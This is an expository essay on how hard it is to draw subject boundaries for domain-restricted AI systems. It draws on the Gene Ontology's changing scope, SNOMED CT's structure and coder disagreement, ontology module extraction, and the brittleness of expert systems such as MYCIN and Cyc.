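Since the integration, an editor who wants a GO term for a chemical missing from ChEBI has had to wait for ChEBI's curators to add it. GO doesn't have to cover every chemical in ChEBI, though. Hill and colleagues expected to leave out most compounds made for experiments if they play no part in natural biology.

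Borrowing chemistry also accidentally brought in some medicine. ChEBI lists roles that a chemical *may* have, such as "drug", and software that combined these roles with GO's terms classified "ATP binding" as a kind of "drug binding". ATP can serve as a drug, but nearly all the ATP in a cell is performing its normal function. Carbon, Douglass and colleagues (2020) report in *The Gene Ontology resource* that the editors stopped using ChEBI's roles to work out how GO terms relate to each other.

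### More species and more meanings

GO mostly grew in its early years. *OnEX* records an increase from 13,163 to 28,250 terms in five years, while the editors withdrew only about 25 a month. Much of this growth came from extending GO to organisms its founders hadn't had in mind.

Adding a species could cause problems with terms that had worked before. GO had listed the enzyme complexes of the tricarboxylic acid cycle as part of the mitochondrion, which is true in animals and plants. But bacteria have the same cycle and no mitochondria, so the editors had to rename the old term and write new ones. They had also used "gametogenesis" to mean the making of eggs and sperm, but botanists use it for the making of a gametophyte, a stage in a plant's life that later produces those cells.

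Specialists could also widen GO's subject by using a word more broadly. GO's "immune response" originally covered only higher vertebrates. Biologists who studied insects and plants also talked about immune systems, so in 2006 the editors finished a revision that brought all these responses together.

Other changes followed new discoveries. Textbooks had said that the cytoskeleton, a cell's internal framework, was found only in cells with a nucleus. Biologists then found such structures in bacteria, which Leonelli and colleagues call a revolutionary advance, and GO's editors deleted the word "eukaryotic" from the definition.

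For a while the editors tried to handle differences between species by labelling terms with the organisms they applied to. "Oogenesis (sensu Insecta)" meant the making of egg cells in insects, and "oogenesis (sensu Mammalia)" the same in mammals. Mayor and Robinson (2014), in *Ontological Realism and Classification*, found that almost 1,000 terms and synonyms carried such labels by October 2007. The editors abandoned the policy that year and began removing the labels, partly because GO's purpose was to describe all species in one vocabulary. Mayor and Robinson see a conflict here between describing biology accurately and making things easy to look up.

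### Removing four thousand terms

GO is now shrinking overall. Aleksander and colleagues (2025) compare the November 2022 and July 2025 releases, which they treat as three years apart.

| Branch | Terms in July 2025 | Added | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular function | 10,155 | 359 | 1,483 |
| Cellular component | 4,052 | 103 | 90 |
| Biological process | 25,699 | 306 | 2,600 |
| Total | 39,906 | 768 | 4,173 |

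In each of the two previous two-year periods, the editors had removed about 1,400 terms, counting those they merged into others, so the pace has roughly doubled. GO lost fewer than 4,173 ideas, because many of the terms have direct replacements.

Many of the removals follow from a narrower definition of a biological process. In 2003 a process was any "phenomenon marked by changes that lead to a particular result", provided gene products were involved. GO even had a general term for death. The editors now require "a genetically encoded biological module or program", meaning a set of steps that an organism's genes equip it to carry out for a biological objective.

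Aleksander and colleagues list five common reasons for removing a term. Most fit fairly clearly under either scope or redundancy, though their list doesn't use those categories.

| Reason for removal | Example | Scope or redundancy? |
|---|---|---|
| It describes the effect of disturbing a gene | Negative regulation of necrotic cell death | Scope |
| It describes a function as if it were a process | Histone H2A acetylation | Redundancy |
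| Curators can now express it by linking simpler terms | Histone H4 acetylation involved in response to DNA damage stimulus | Redundancy |
| It describes a substep or mechanism of a reaction | A sulphur transfer that forms peptidyl-cystine persulfide | Scope |
| Its substrate is too specific or doesn't matter in living things | 4,4′-diapophytoene desaturase | Some of each |

Disturbing a gene is a standard way to find out what it does, but the result can be misleading. If more cells die when a gene is missing, the gene may simply keep cells healthy, without belonging to any programme for preventing that kind of death. Similarly, a car engine seizes without oil, but the oil's function is to lubricate the engine, not to regulate seizing.

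The 2023 paper by Aleksander and colleagues gives clearer examples, from the previous two years, of terms that came from confusing what scientists measure with what organisms do. Doctors measure urea in the blood to see whether the kidneys are working, and GO had a term for "urea homeostasis", or keeping urea at a steady level. The editors decided that the normal process behind the measurement was kidney function, and moved annotations to a term for secretion by the kidney where the evidence allowed. They also removed "rubidium ion transport", because rubidium has no role of its own in the body and experimenters use it to trace the movement of potassium.

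Removing a redundant term, by contrast, needn't remove any knowledge from GO. For example, the editors dropped the process "DNA methylation on cytosine" because the function branch already had a term for the enzyme activity that carries it out. They moved many of the affected genes to a process term for the purpose of the methylation, which is to pack DNA into a compact form. GO still covers the reaction, but as a function instead of a process.

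They can remove long combined terms for a similar reason. Since about 2018, curators have been linking annotations into diagrams called GO Causal Activity Models, which show how one molecule's activity affects another's. A diagram can show that a histone change happens in response to DNA damage, so GO doesn't need a separate term for the combination.

GO's editors have also removed some terms for reasons other than scope or redundancy. Researchers identified a protein as interleukin-14, then published a correction because they had misread the gene. The editors withdrew all seven terms that mentioned interleukin-14.

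Aleksander and colleagues don't give a number for each reason, so we can't tell how many of the 4,173 removals came from a change of scope. Over 1,000 were enzyme terms, some redundant and some out of scope. The removals don't mean that GO's subject has shrunk by a tenth, but they weren't all tidying up. The editors changed their minds about what belongs in the subject when they stopped counting the effects of a disturbed gene as biological processes.

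### Using a boundary that moves

*Understanding how and why the Gene Ontology and its annotations evolve* calls the idea that GO is complete and stable a major misconception. Many researchers use GO despite its instability, and Carbon and colleagues reported in 2020 that more than 100,000 scientific publications had cited it. GO evidently didn't need all its old terms to record new discoveries. While the editors were removing those 4,173 terms, the number of annotations based on experiments rose from about 997,000 to 1,135,000, and a reviewed set now covers 84% of human protein-coding genes.

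The Gene Ontology Consortium makes the changes tolerable by recording them. A withdrawn term keeps its identifier and gets an "obsolete" tag, an explanation and, where possible, a suggested replacement. Old releases stay available, and researchers should say which one they used, because the same experiment can give different results with a different release. Curators also have to repair the annotations. Replacing a group of histone-binding terms meant reviewing more than 2,000 annotations by hand.

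GO may now be stabilizing. Its editors consider it reasonably complete in most areas of biology, and curators ask for new terms less often than they used to. Much of the recent change comes from a systematic review of terms that had been added one request at a time, and the editors may not need to repeat it on this scale. Still, they couldn't have drawn today's boundary in 1998, because some of it depends on experiments that nobody had done yet.

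A changing boundary would be harder for an AI developer to handle than for GO's editors. The editors can tag a term as obsolete and publish a new release, but reclassifying a document doesn't change a model that has already been trained on it. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative has used GO in training rBio, a language model for biology, to check answers and reward those that agree with established knowledge. If GO's editors later withdraw a term that affected those rewards, the existing model won't change until someone retrains it.

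## Where does the clinical vocabulary SNOMED CT end?

Unlike the Gene Ontology, SNOMED CT, a vocabulary for health records, has to cover diseases and almost anything else a doctor or nurse may need to write down about a patient. Each concept has a numerical code, so a computer can find every patient with kidney stones even if their doctors used different words. SNOMED CT grew out of a vocabulary that the College of American Pathologists published in 1965, and took its present form in 2002 after a merger with another clinical vocabulary, according to *Evaluating lexical similarity and modeling discrepancies in the procedure hierarchy*. It is still changing, and the US National Library of Medicine's page *SNOMED CT International Edition* lists a new release for every month of 2026 up to November.

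SNOMED CT has about 368,000 active concepts, roughly nine times the number of terms in GO. The editors have withdrawn another 146,000, but old health records may still contain them.

### What a health record has to mention

SNOMED International, which maintains the vocabulary, sorts the concepts into 19 top-level hierarchies. The table gives recent counts for eleven of them, with examples mostly from the organisation's *SNOMED CT Concept Model*.

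| Hierarchy | Active concepts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical finding | 122,594 | Asthma, headache, normal breath sounds |
| Procedure | 59,167 | Removal of the appendix, physiotherapy |
| Body structure | 42,041 | Mitral valve |
| Pharmaceutical product | 25,844 | Amoxicillin 250 mg capsule |
| Organism | 33,795 | *Streptococcus pyogenes*, tsetse flies |
| Substance | 27,494 | Insulin, methane |
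| Physical object | 13,902 | Vena cava filter, automobile |
| Social context | 4,428 | Occupation, religious belief |
| Event | 3,296 | Flood, earthquake |
| Environment or location | 1,872 | Intensive care unit, Denmark |
| Physical force | 172 | Friction, alternating current |

Findings and procedures, which most people would think of as medicine, make up just under half of the active concepts. The seven hierarchies from organisms to physical forces make up 23%. Some of these concepts are plainly medical, such as the vena cava filter, which catches blood clots. But a developer who used all of SNOMED CT as a block-list for medicine would also remove text about floods, cars and Denmark.

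The editors include these things partly because they define diseases by linking them to other concepts. One link is to the part of the body a disease affects. Another is to its direct cause, which may be an organism, a substance or a physical force, so the editors can't fully define an electrical injury without a concept for electric current. This is leakage by dependence, and it affects even a much smaller vocabulary. NLM publishes a subset of SNOMED CT for problem lists, which summarize what is wrong with a patient. The subset takes its concepts from only four hierarchies, so a hospital recording a left kidney stone still has to combine "kidney stone" with "left", which comes from a fifth.

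SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026) records the withdrawal of eleven findings of the form "awaiting" a procedure, because they are administrative and so outside the international vocabulary's scope. Yet SNOMED International's description of its hierarchies still gives "endoscopy arranged" as an example of a valid concept, and it's hard to see why arranging an endoscopy is clinical if waiting for one isn't. The same release added about 400 concepts for chromosome bands, partly to give the locations of genes that SNOMED International is now adding.

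### Does a code name a disease or the situation of having it?

SNOMED CT's editors place disorders among the clinical findings and label each concept with its type. An epileptic seizure is a finding, for example, while epilepsy is a disorder. Roughly, a disorder is always abnormal and tends to persist, while a finding can be temporary or normal. People don't always use the labels as the editors intended. *Translating and evaluating historic phenotyping algorithms using SNOMED CT* warns that clinicians may have recorded cancers with codes for abnormal tissue, which are meant for laboratory reports. A researcher who searched only for disorder codes would miss those patients.

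It is also unclear what a disorder code refers to. *Conditions vs. Situations* (Schulz 2012) gives the example of someone who has broken both forearm bones, the radius and the ulna. SNOMED CT treats "fracture of radius and ulna" as a kind of "fracture of radius". This is correct if the codes refer to the situation of having an injury, because anyone who has broken both bones has broken the radius. But it is wrong if they refer to the injuries, because a pair of fractures isn't a kind of fracture of one bone.

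The same problem arises with tetralogy of Fallot, a combination of four heart defects that includes a narrowed pulmonary valve. SNOMED CT classifies the tetralogy as a kind of narrowed pulmonary valve. Schulz borrows Harold Solbrig's comparison to a traffic light, which has a red light as a part but isn't a kind of red light.

Schulz, Alan Rector, Jean-Marie Rodrigues and Kent Spackman examined a sample of 400 disorder concepts to see how common this was. They looked at each concept's full name, its formal definition and the more specific concepts below it. About 11% made sense only as situations, and the rest could be read either way. The four specialists found it hard to agree, and Schulz describes the boundary between the two readings as fuzzy.

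They favoured treating every disorder code as a situation, because two rules then hold:

- If every *A* is a *B*, then having *A* is a case of having *B*.
- If every *A* has a *B* as a part, then having *A* is also a case of having *B*.

The first rule preserves the links that were already correct for diseases. The second makes the links for the forearm and the heart correct as well. The alternative was to rebuild the hierarchy around diseases, which Schulz expected to take a huge effort and many difficult decisions.

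This solution has drawbacks. No condition is both a narrowing of the mitral valve and a narrowing of the tricuspid valve, but *Findings as Clinical Situations* (2012) points out that one patient can have both conditions, so the two situations overlap. This is a problem for the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which governments use to count illnesses and deaths, because statisticians usually want categories that don't overlap. Ceusters and Pengput, in *Axiomatizing SNOMED CT Disorders*, object that a code for a cancer would mean "having" the cancer rather than the cancer itself. They propose keeping both readings and writing logical rules to translate between SNOMED CT and BFO, in which a disorder is something in the patient's body.

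What a domain boundary allows can depend on how we interpret the codes. Suppose a developer wants a system to know about diseases but not about patients. The boundary allows all the codes if they name diseases but, strictly, none if they name phases of a patient's life, even though the clinical records are the same in both cases.

Settling the question was part of a plan to align SNOMED CT with ICD-11, the newest version of the classification. Schulz describes the aim as a common core in which each ICD-11 category, except headings used only for navigation, would correspond to exactly one SNOMED CT concept and share a written definition with it. Both organisations chose the situation reading. But in July 2026 the disease map included with SNOMED CT still linked to the 2016 version of ICD-10. That map is complete and the editors keep it up to date, so people can translate between the systems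 without a common core.

The situation reading also leaves some cases undecided. A patient may be anaemic because of bleeding that has since stopped, so "anaemia due to bleeding" shouldn't automatically count as a kind of bleeding. Other combinations require both conditions to be present. SNOMED International's *Disorder Combination Modeling* states that its editors have no standard way to tell these two types of combination apart.

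### The code and the form around it

Suppose two patients each had a father with diabetes. The first patient's hospital uses software with a "Family history" section, where the doctor enters the code for diabetes mellitus. The second patient's hospital uses software without that section, so the doctor enters a single code that means "family history of diabetes mellitus". Both records are correct. But a researcher who searches both hospitals' records for the diabetes code, without checking the headings, will count the first patient as diabetic. A researcher who searches for the family-history code will miss that patient.

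SNOMED International's *Terminology / Information Model Boundary Issues* gives three ways to record that a doctor suspects heart disease.

| Method | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| One code | 394886001, "suspected heart disease" |
| Several codes in one expression | 56265001, "heart disease", with the finding context "suspected" |
| A code and a separate field | Diagnosis: 56265001, "heart disease". Type: 148006, "preliminary diagnosis" |

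Negation is riskier, because both the form and the code can express it. If a doctor ticks "absent" on a form and then picks a code that already means a symptom is absent, the record might mean that the patient has the symptom, or the tick might equally be harmless repetition or emphasis. SNOMED International advises having clear rules for combining the form's answer with the code.

The official division between vocabulary and record structure doesn't settle where to put family history or qualifiers like "suspected" and "absent". SNOMED International's *Terminology and Information Models in Healthcare* assigns questions of what, how and why to the vocabulary, and questions of who, when and where to the record structure. Family history is partly a "who", which suggests leaving it to the record structure. But "suspected" and "absent" concern *whether* the patient has the disease, a question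 on neither list.

*Managing overlap between SNOMED CT and HL7-RIM*, a 2009 presentation, draws the line differently, treating SNOMED CT as a description of patients and their bodies and the record format as a description of information. On that basis, "suspected sarcoma" belongs in the record format, because it describes what a doctor thinks and the patient may have no sarcoma. SNOMED CT nevertheless has nearly 5,000 concepts with this sort of context built in, and hospitals whose record formats lack the right fields need them.

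HL7, which writes standards for exchanging health data, set up a project called TermInfo to deal with the overlap. The project's draft standard expired in May 2009, and HL7's *TermInfo Project* describes a new and larger effort that began in January 2012. HL7's *2.1 Introduction* accepts that there will often be several ways to record the same thing, but argues that this needn't matter if clear rules allow a computer to convert one into another.

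A computer can sometimes use SNOMED CT's formal definitions to tell that two records mean the same thing. For example, it can match "pain" with the site "foot" to the single code "foot pain". It can't yet use them to match two common ways of recording a twin pregnancy, because the editors haven't fully defined the concepts involved. SNOMED International now describes and permits two approaches, one that puts context in the record's fields and one that puts it in the code. Each hospital can therefore have a clear boundary, but anyone who combines data from several hospitals has to find out where each one drew it.

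An AI developer who filters text in small pieces has a similar problem. A heading such as "Family history" changes what the sentences below it are about, and a filter that processes each sentence separately can't take the heading into account.

### How the foot got into the pelvis

Many of SNOMED CT's classifications come from software called a classifier, which works out what follows from the definitions people have written. If an editor defines a disease by its site in the liver, the classifier puts it among the liver diseases. This saves a great deal of work, but a mistake about anatomy can cause the software to misclassify many diseases.

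To make the inference work for parts of organs, SNOMED CT uses three concepts for each organ. "Entire liver" means a whole liver, "liver part" means a piece of one, and "liver structure" means either. A lobe of the liver is a liver structure, so the classifier can conclude that a disease of the lobe is a disease of the liver. Brown, Gao and Clunie (2021) explain in *What is the abdomen?* that, to prevent false inferences, one structure can go under another only if it lies entirely inside the other. The aorta runs through both the chest and the abdomen, so putting it under the chest would classify every disease of its abdominal section as a chest disease.

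In *Ontological analysis of SNOMED CT* (2008), Héja, Surján and Varga had already found that the hierarchy mixed "is a" relations with "part of" relations, which got in the way of formal reasoning. In *Getting the foot out of the pelvis* (2011), Alan Rector, Sam Brandt and Thomas Schneider described how this confusion affected common diagnoses. They wanted to use SNOMED CT in two practical projects, so they checked where it placed the concepts on NLM's problem list. It placed the arteries of the foot in the abdomen. It also classified diabetes as a disease of the abdomen, which follows logically if a definition gives the pancreas as the site of the disease. It left heart attacks out of ischaemic heart disease, the category for hearts that get too little blood, so a researcher searching that category would have missed them.

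Rector and his colleagues called their study an "experiment of opportunity" and didn't claim to have found every error. They concluded that they couldn't use the hierarchies without significant changes. But most of the errors were systematic, so correcting one faulty definition would usually repair many classifications. They estimated that a small team could check the whole problem list in under two years.

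Other disagreements about anatomy arise because anatomists and doctors divide the body for different purposes, not because either is mistaken. A leading ontology of anatomy includes the vertebrae of the lower back in the abdomen, as part of its rear wall, but doctors wouldn't call a slipped disc an abdominal complaint. The ontology also leaves out the skin of the navel, which doctors count as abdominal. Brown and colleagues list seven meanings of "abdomen" and compare how six reference vocabularies use the word. Two exclude the pelvis, two include it, one is inconsistent and one is unclear.

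Brown and colleagues repaired this part of SNOMED CT by giving the main meanings separate concepts. As a result, an amendment to DICOM, the standard format for medical images, replaces a withdrawn code for the abdomen and pelvis with one for a full slice of the trunk, since a scan shows the whole thickness of the body and not just the organs. Repairs to the rest of the anatomy have been slower. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT July 2022 International Edition* (2022) reports that the editors planned to define about 35,000 anatomical concepts with proper "part of" links. Eleven years after Rector's study, they had finished about 2,000, for the skin and related structures.

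### Do expert coders agree?

The clearest test of whether categories have sharp boundaries in practice is to give several experts the same material and compare their choices. For *Variation of SNOMED CT Coding of Clinical Research Concepts Among Coding Experts*, Andrews, Richesson and Krischer (2007) sent 319 questions and answers from 15 studies of rare diseases to three professional medical coding companies. Each company had to choose SNOMED CT concepts for the main idea in each question.

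All three companies agreed on only 33% of the items, and the two most similar agreed on 44%, according to a summary of the results in *CUILESS2016*. These figures ignore any disagreement over modifiers. Andrews and colleagues also calculated Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

where *D*ₒ is the disagreement they observed and *D*ₑ is the disagreement they would expect by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and choosing at random gives about 0. They found no significant agreement.

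Some of the companies might have used different codes for the same meaning, as with "foot pain". In a follow-up, *Comparing Heterogeneous SNOMED CT Coding of Clinical Research Concepts*, Andrews, Patrick and colleagues (2008) used the formal definitions to look for such matches. They found that the results were still not acceptably comparable, and called for clearer and perhaps simpler rules.

Rules seem to help. In *Mapping the categories of the Swedish primary health care version of ICD-10*, two coders independently chose a SNOMED CT concept for each category in a list of diagnoses used by Swedish family doctors. They worked through the list in three batches and developed rules as they went.

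| Batch | Categories | Same concept chosen |
|---|---|---|
| A | 323 | 223 (69%) |
| B | 326 | 254 (78%) |
| C | 323 | 269 (83%) |

The batches contained different categories, so the last one may simply have been easier. Some of the remaining disagreements came from slips, such as overlooking the word "acute". Others arose because SNOMED CT offered several similar concepts, often without written definitions to distinguish them. The coders were fairly confident in their own matches, rating 85% and 88% of them as completely concordant.

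*CUILESS2016* also reports better agreement than Andrews and colleagues found. Its annotators' exact agreement was 10% higher than that of the closest two companies, even though it counted disagreements over modifiers. The difference may be due to the material, since research questionnaires about rare diseases are probably harder to code than ordinary diagnoses.

All these tests are stricter than an AI developer needs. Two coders who choose different codes for a rash still agree that it is medical, which is all that matters to a developer who only wants to separate medicine from everything else. Low agreement on codes therefore doesn't show that people would disagree as often about what counts as medicine.

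One result from the Swedish trial comes closer to testing that boundary. ICD-10 has a chapter for reasons to see a doctor other than illness, such as a check-up or a vaccination. The two coders chose the same concept for only 23% of the categories in that chapter, far below their rate for the whole list. They had the most trouble where medicine overlaps with the rest of life, and a developer would have to draw the subject boundary in that same area.

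## How much knowledge from other fields does a subject need?

Subjects differ in how much outside knowledge they need. SNOMED CT's editors can't define an electrical injury without referring to electric current, but they don't need the rest of physics. If a subject needs only a short, fixed list of outside facts, a developer can include those facts and exclude the rest. That won't work if each new question may require different outside facts.

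### Borrowing two terms from medicine

Logicians have stated this problem most exactly. In *Modular Reuse of Ontologies*, Cuenca Grau, Horrocks and colleagues (2008) imagine someone who maintains an ontology of research projects and knows little medicine. Some of the projects concern cystic fibrosis and other genetic disorders, so this person wants to borrow the terms "cystic fibrosis" and "genetic disorder" from a large medical ontology without importing all of it.

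Someone who borrows terms from a medical ontology can accidentally change what they mean. Suppose the borrower is writing an ontology of projects and wants to state that every project focused on cystic fibrosis is also focused on a genetic disorder, but a technical slip makes the rule also cover anything with no focus. Such a thing would have to focus on a genetic disorder, which is a contradiction, so everything must have a focus. The project ontology also states that only projects have a focus, so everything is a project, including diseases. Another rule, meant to keep projects and diseases apart, states that no project is both a case of cystic fibrosis and a genetic disorder. Because the medical ontology classes cystic fibrosis as a genetic disorder, the two ontologies together imply that cystic fibrosis does not exist.

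Logicians use the idea of a conservative extension to rule this out. Let *O* be an ontology, *O*₁ a part of it and *S* a set of terms. *O* is a conservative extension of *O*₁ for *S* if, for every statement α that uses only terms in *S*,

*O* ⊨ α if and only if *O*₁ ⊨ α

where ⊨ means "implies". In other words, the rest of *O* adds no new conclusions about those terms. The project rules fail this test, because adding them to the medical ontology produces a new conclusion about a disease.

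The borrower can use the same idea to decide how much of the medical ontology to import. A module is a part of an ontology that yields every conclusion the whole yields about a chosen set of terms. It must still do so when combined with any other ontology that shares only those terms.

The medical ontology in the example has five statements, which simplify the medicine:

- M1: Cystic fibrosis is, by definition, fibrosis that is located in the pancreas and has a genetic origin.
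- M2: Genetic fibrosis is, by definition, fibrosis that has a genetic origin.
- M3: All fibrosis located in the pancreas is genetic fibrosis.
- M4: All genetic fibrosis is a genetic disorder.
- M5: The gene DEFBI is an immune-protein gene associated with cystic fibrosis.

The borrower needs one conclusion from these statements, that cystic fibrosis is a genetic disorder. M1 and M2 imply that cystic fibrosis is genetic fibrosis, and adding M4 implies that it is a genetic disorder, so M1, M2 and M4 form a module. M1, M3 and M4 form another, because M3 gives a second route to genetic fibrosis. Removing any statement from either module would lose the conclusion. Searching for the borrowed terms is a poor way to find a module, because it would return M5, which mentions cystic fibrosis but isn't needed, and miss M2, which the borrower may need even though it mentions neither term.

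Cuenca Grau and colleagues proved that, for ontologies in OWL DL, a standard and very expressive language, no algorithm can always tell whether part of an ontology is a module for a given set of terms. Their proof uses a puzzle about covering an endless floor with square tiles, given rules about which tiles may lie next to each other. An algorithm that recognised modules could also separate the sets of tiles that can't cover the floor from those that cover it in a repeating pattern, and no algorithm can do that reliably.

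This leaves the borrower without a general way to find the smallest module, but it is still possible to find one that is certainly big enough. The usual method tests each statement for "locality". One pretends that nothing falls under any term outside the chosen list. If the statement is then automatically true, it tells us nothing about the chosen terms, so one leaves it out. Otherwise one includes it, adds all its terms to the list and tests the omitted statements again. Starting from "cystic fibrosis" and "genetic disorder", the procedure goes like this:

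| Step | Statement | If nothing falls under the unlisted terms | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M2 | Both sides are empty, so it is true | Leave out for now |
| 2 | M3 | Both sides are empty, so it is true | Leave out for now |
| 3 | M1 | Cystic fibrosis would have no cases, which may be false | Include, and list fibrosis, pancreas, genetic origin and two relations |
| 4 | M3 | Fibrosis of the pancreas would have no cases, which may be false | Include, and list genetic fibrosis |
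| 5 | M4 | Both of its terms are listed, and it may be false | Include |
| 6 | M5 | There is no such gene, so it is true | Leave out |
| 7 | M2 | All of its terms are now listed, and it may be false | Include |

The result is M1 to M4, one statement more than necessary. The two disease names bring in an organ and the idea of a genetic origin, but not the gene, because M5 describes the gene in terms of the disease and no statement in this ontology does the reverse. One subject can depend on another without the other depending on it, which helps a developer who wants to keep only one of two neighbouring subjects.

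*Ontology Module Extraction via Datalog Reasoning* (2014) calls these methods "surprisingly effective in practice", but cites evidence that their modules can be much larger than necessary. Logicians have since found ways to make the modules more compact, though the method in *Efficient Computation of General Modules for ALC Ontologies (Extended Version)* (2023) still starts by extracting a locality-based module.

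### Small modules and large ones

Cuenca Grau and colleagues measured how large modules are in real ontologies by extracting one for every concept in several well-known ontologies. The table gives six of their results.

| Ontology | Subject | Concepts | Average module | Largest module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNOMED CT | Health records | 255,318 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Gene Ontology | Gene products | 22,357 | 0.05% | 0.4% |
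| NCI | Cancer | 27,772 | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| SWEET | Earth science | 1,816 | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| GALEN (full) | Medicine | 24,089 | 3.5% | 29.8% |
| DOLCE-Lite | The most general categories | 499 | 24.6% | 37.3% |

An average concept in SNOMED CT depends on about 130 others, out of a quarter of a million. Cuenca Grau and colleagues also tried an older program that collects every statement mentioning a term, then every statement mentioning the terms in those, and so on. It returned the whole ontology whatever term they started from, because nearly everything in SNOMED CT is connected to everything else, even where one concept doesn't depend on another.

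In GALEN, by contrast, many modules were small, many were very large, and almost none were in between. A large number had between 6,515 and 6,535 concepts, which suggests that thousands of GALEN's concepts are defined in a loop. If the definition of the heart mentions blood, that of blood mentions vessels, and that of vessels mentions the heart, anyone who borrows one of the three gets them all, along with whatever else their definitions mention. DOLCE, an upper-level ontology like BFO, has only 499 concepts, but its builders defined them so thoroughly in terms of each other that the average one depends on a quarter of the rest.

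SNOMED CT and GALEN both describe medicine, but GALEN's average module is 70 times larger as a share of the whole ontology. Much of that difference comes from how much their builders wrote down, so SNOMED CT's small modules do not show that health records are a nearly closed subject. NCI's modules are small partly because it records little detail. All it contains about the classification of a DNA sequence is a short chain of broader categories, ending in a kind of anatomy. Cuenca Grau and colleagues likewise attribute SWEET's small modules to its being "heavily underspecified". The Gene Ontology's figure dates from before its editors completed the chemical definitions that tie it to ChEBI.

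Each of these modules also covers only one concept. A system confined to cardiology would need the modules for thousands of concepts, and nobody can tell from the averages how much those would overlap. Module sizes are good evidence of how much written definitions depend on each other, and they give a minimum for the subject itself.

### Programs that fell off the edge

Developers of early expert systems discovered how much knowledge nobody had written down. These programs apply rules collected from specialists, usually of the form "if these things are true, conclude that". In the 1970s and 1980s, developers built thousands of them for jobs such as diagnosing infections and configuring computers.

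Some domain-restricted systems were very good within their subjects. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) describes how Dendral, a program begun in the 1960s, worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For the formula C₂₀H₄₃N, geometry alone allows 42,867,912 arrangements of the atoms. Rules about how many bonds each atom forms reduced these to 14,715,814. Rules for interpreting a mass spectrum, together with basic chemistry, left about a million, and rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance left one. All of this knowledge came from chemistry and its instruments, and the program needed no information about what the molecule would be used for.

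MYCIN, which recommended antibiotics, also did well within its subject. Outside specialists rated its advice at least as highly as that of doctors at Stanford. But the computer scientist John McCarthy reported in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) that, for a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would have died first from the dehydration that cholera causes. MYCIN had no rules about keeping a patient alive in the meantime, though a doctor using it would have known to do so.

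Lenat and Feigenbaum call expert systems brittle because they perform at a high level until they reach the limit of their knowledge, then become useless almost at once. They imagine a program for skin diseases that examines a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body and diagnoses measles. They also describe a scheduling program for a factory where someone accidentally drills a hole through the base of a milling machine. People can see that the machine will still work for large parts but not for small ones, which might fall through. The program couldn't work this out because its developers had represented the machine only as something to schedule.

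People fail more gently because they can fall back on other knowledge. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can use general electronics, then experience with other products from the same company. After that, the engineer can treat the circuit like plumbing and look for leaks, or try hitting it. The breadth hypothesis, which came from cases like this, holds that acting intelligently in unexpected situations often requires falling back on increasingly general knowledge or drawing analogies with specific knowledge from distant subjects.

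Lenat and Feigenbaum admit that they had less evidence for this than for their claim that experts need specialist knowledge. Much of it came from language. "The box is in the pen" and "the ink is in the pen" use "pen" in different senses, and readers choose the right one because they know how big things are. A researcher could give a program the facts it needed for one page of text, but the next page would need more. They also exempted some tasks from the hypothesis, including those for which an adequate algorithm already exists, so a chess program doesn't need knowledge of unrelated fields.

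The hypothesis bears on Drexler's plan to build a capable system from narrow specialists. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that connecting many expert systems would require nearly all of common sense, because each system's developers had simplified the world in a different way. The component that connects them would then be the general system the designer was trying to avoid. Drexler's formal descriptions might avoid this problem in engineering, where both sides can agree on units and materials, but it is hard to see what could connect medicine and law in the same way.

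### Writing down common sense

Lenat's response was Cyc, a project to enter common sense into a computer by hand. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) argues that machine learning and language understanding had both stalled because they lacked "a substantial base of real world knowledge". The team went through encyclopedia articles sentence by sentence and recorded what the writer assumed the reader already knew. For example, if people burn coke to turn ore into metal, the metal must be worth more than the coke or the ore.

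In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that a useful version of Cyc would take under a million entries, about 200 person-years and $50 million, after which it would learn mainly by reading. Cyc eventually took about 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and it held some 30 million statements, but the expected burst of learning never came. This shows that people who had thought hard about the amount of background knowledge badly underestimated the work of writing it down, though it doesn't refute the breadth hypothesis. Language models later got much of this background knowledge from text, without anyone having to list it.

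The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith doubted that listing facts was the right approach. In *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991), he complained that Lenat and Feigenbaum had jumped from grand hypotheses to detailed data entry, skipping questions in between such as what makes an entry mean anything. He thought meaning depends on use and circumstances, and that people's understanding is bound up with acting in the world. "It's late" means one thing at a party and another at an airport, and no dictionary entry settles which. On this view, a system with a longer encyclopedia isn't necessarily able to apply what is in it. If Cantwell Smith is right, developers can't measure how much a subject needs from other fields by counting facts, because part of what it needs is skill in using them.

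Lenat and Feigenbaum gave up on making all of Cyc's statements consistent, pointing out that physicists worked for decades with incompatible wave and particle models of light. Cyc's developers later brought boundaries back by dividing the collection into microtheories, groups of statements that share certain assumptions. Statements within a microtheory should agree but may contradict those in another, so vampires can exist in a microtheory about fiction and not in one about biology. A specialised microtheory can inherit statements from more general ones, so it doesn't need to repeat that people have parents.

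A project meant to overcome the narrowness of expert systems therefore ended up with a great many partitions. Unlike domain boundaries, these partitions specify which assumptions apply, and the computer can still consult another microtheory when necessary.

Lenat and Feigenbaum also suggested a compromise closer to a domain-restricted system. A "botanists' workstation" would contain very general knowledge, the broad principles of botany and some of its details, and methods for using botanical databases. It would leave out the details of other subjects. Confining a system to botany would probably involve something like this, which is much less restrictive than the word "botany" suggests.

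### Can botany matter to astronomy?

Philosophers have given a more general reason to expect outside knowledge to matter. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), Quine argued that observations never test one statement by itself, a view called holism. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that astronomers had calculated for it. Instead of rejecting Newton's law of gravity, they supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed, some astronomers looked for another planet, but there was none, and Einstein's new theory of gravity later explained Mercury's path. Each calculation depended on many statements, so astronomers couldn't tell from a failed prediction alone which one to give up.

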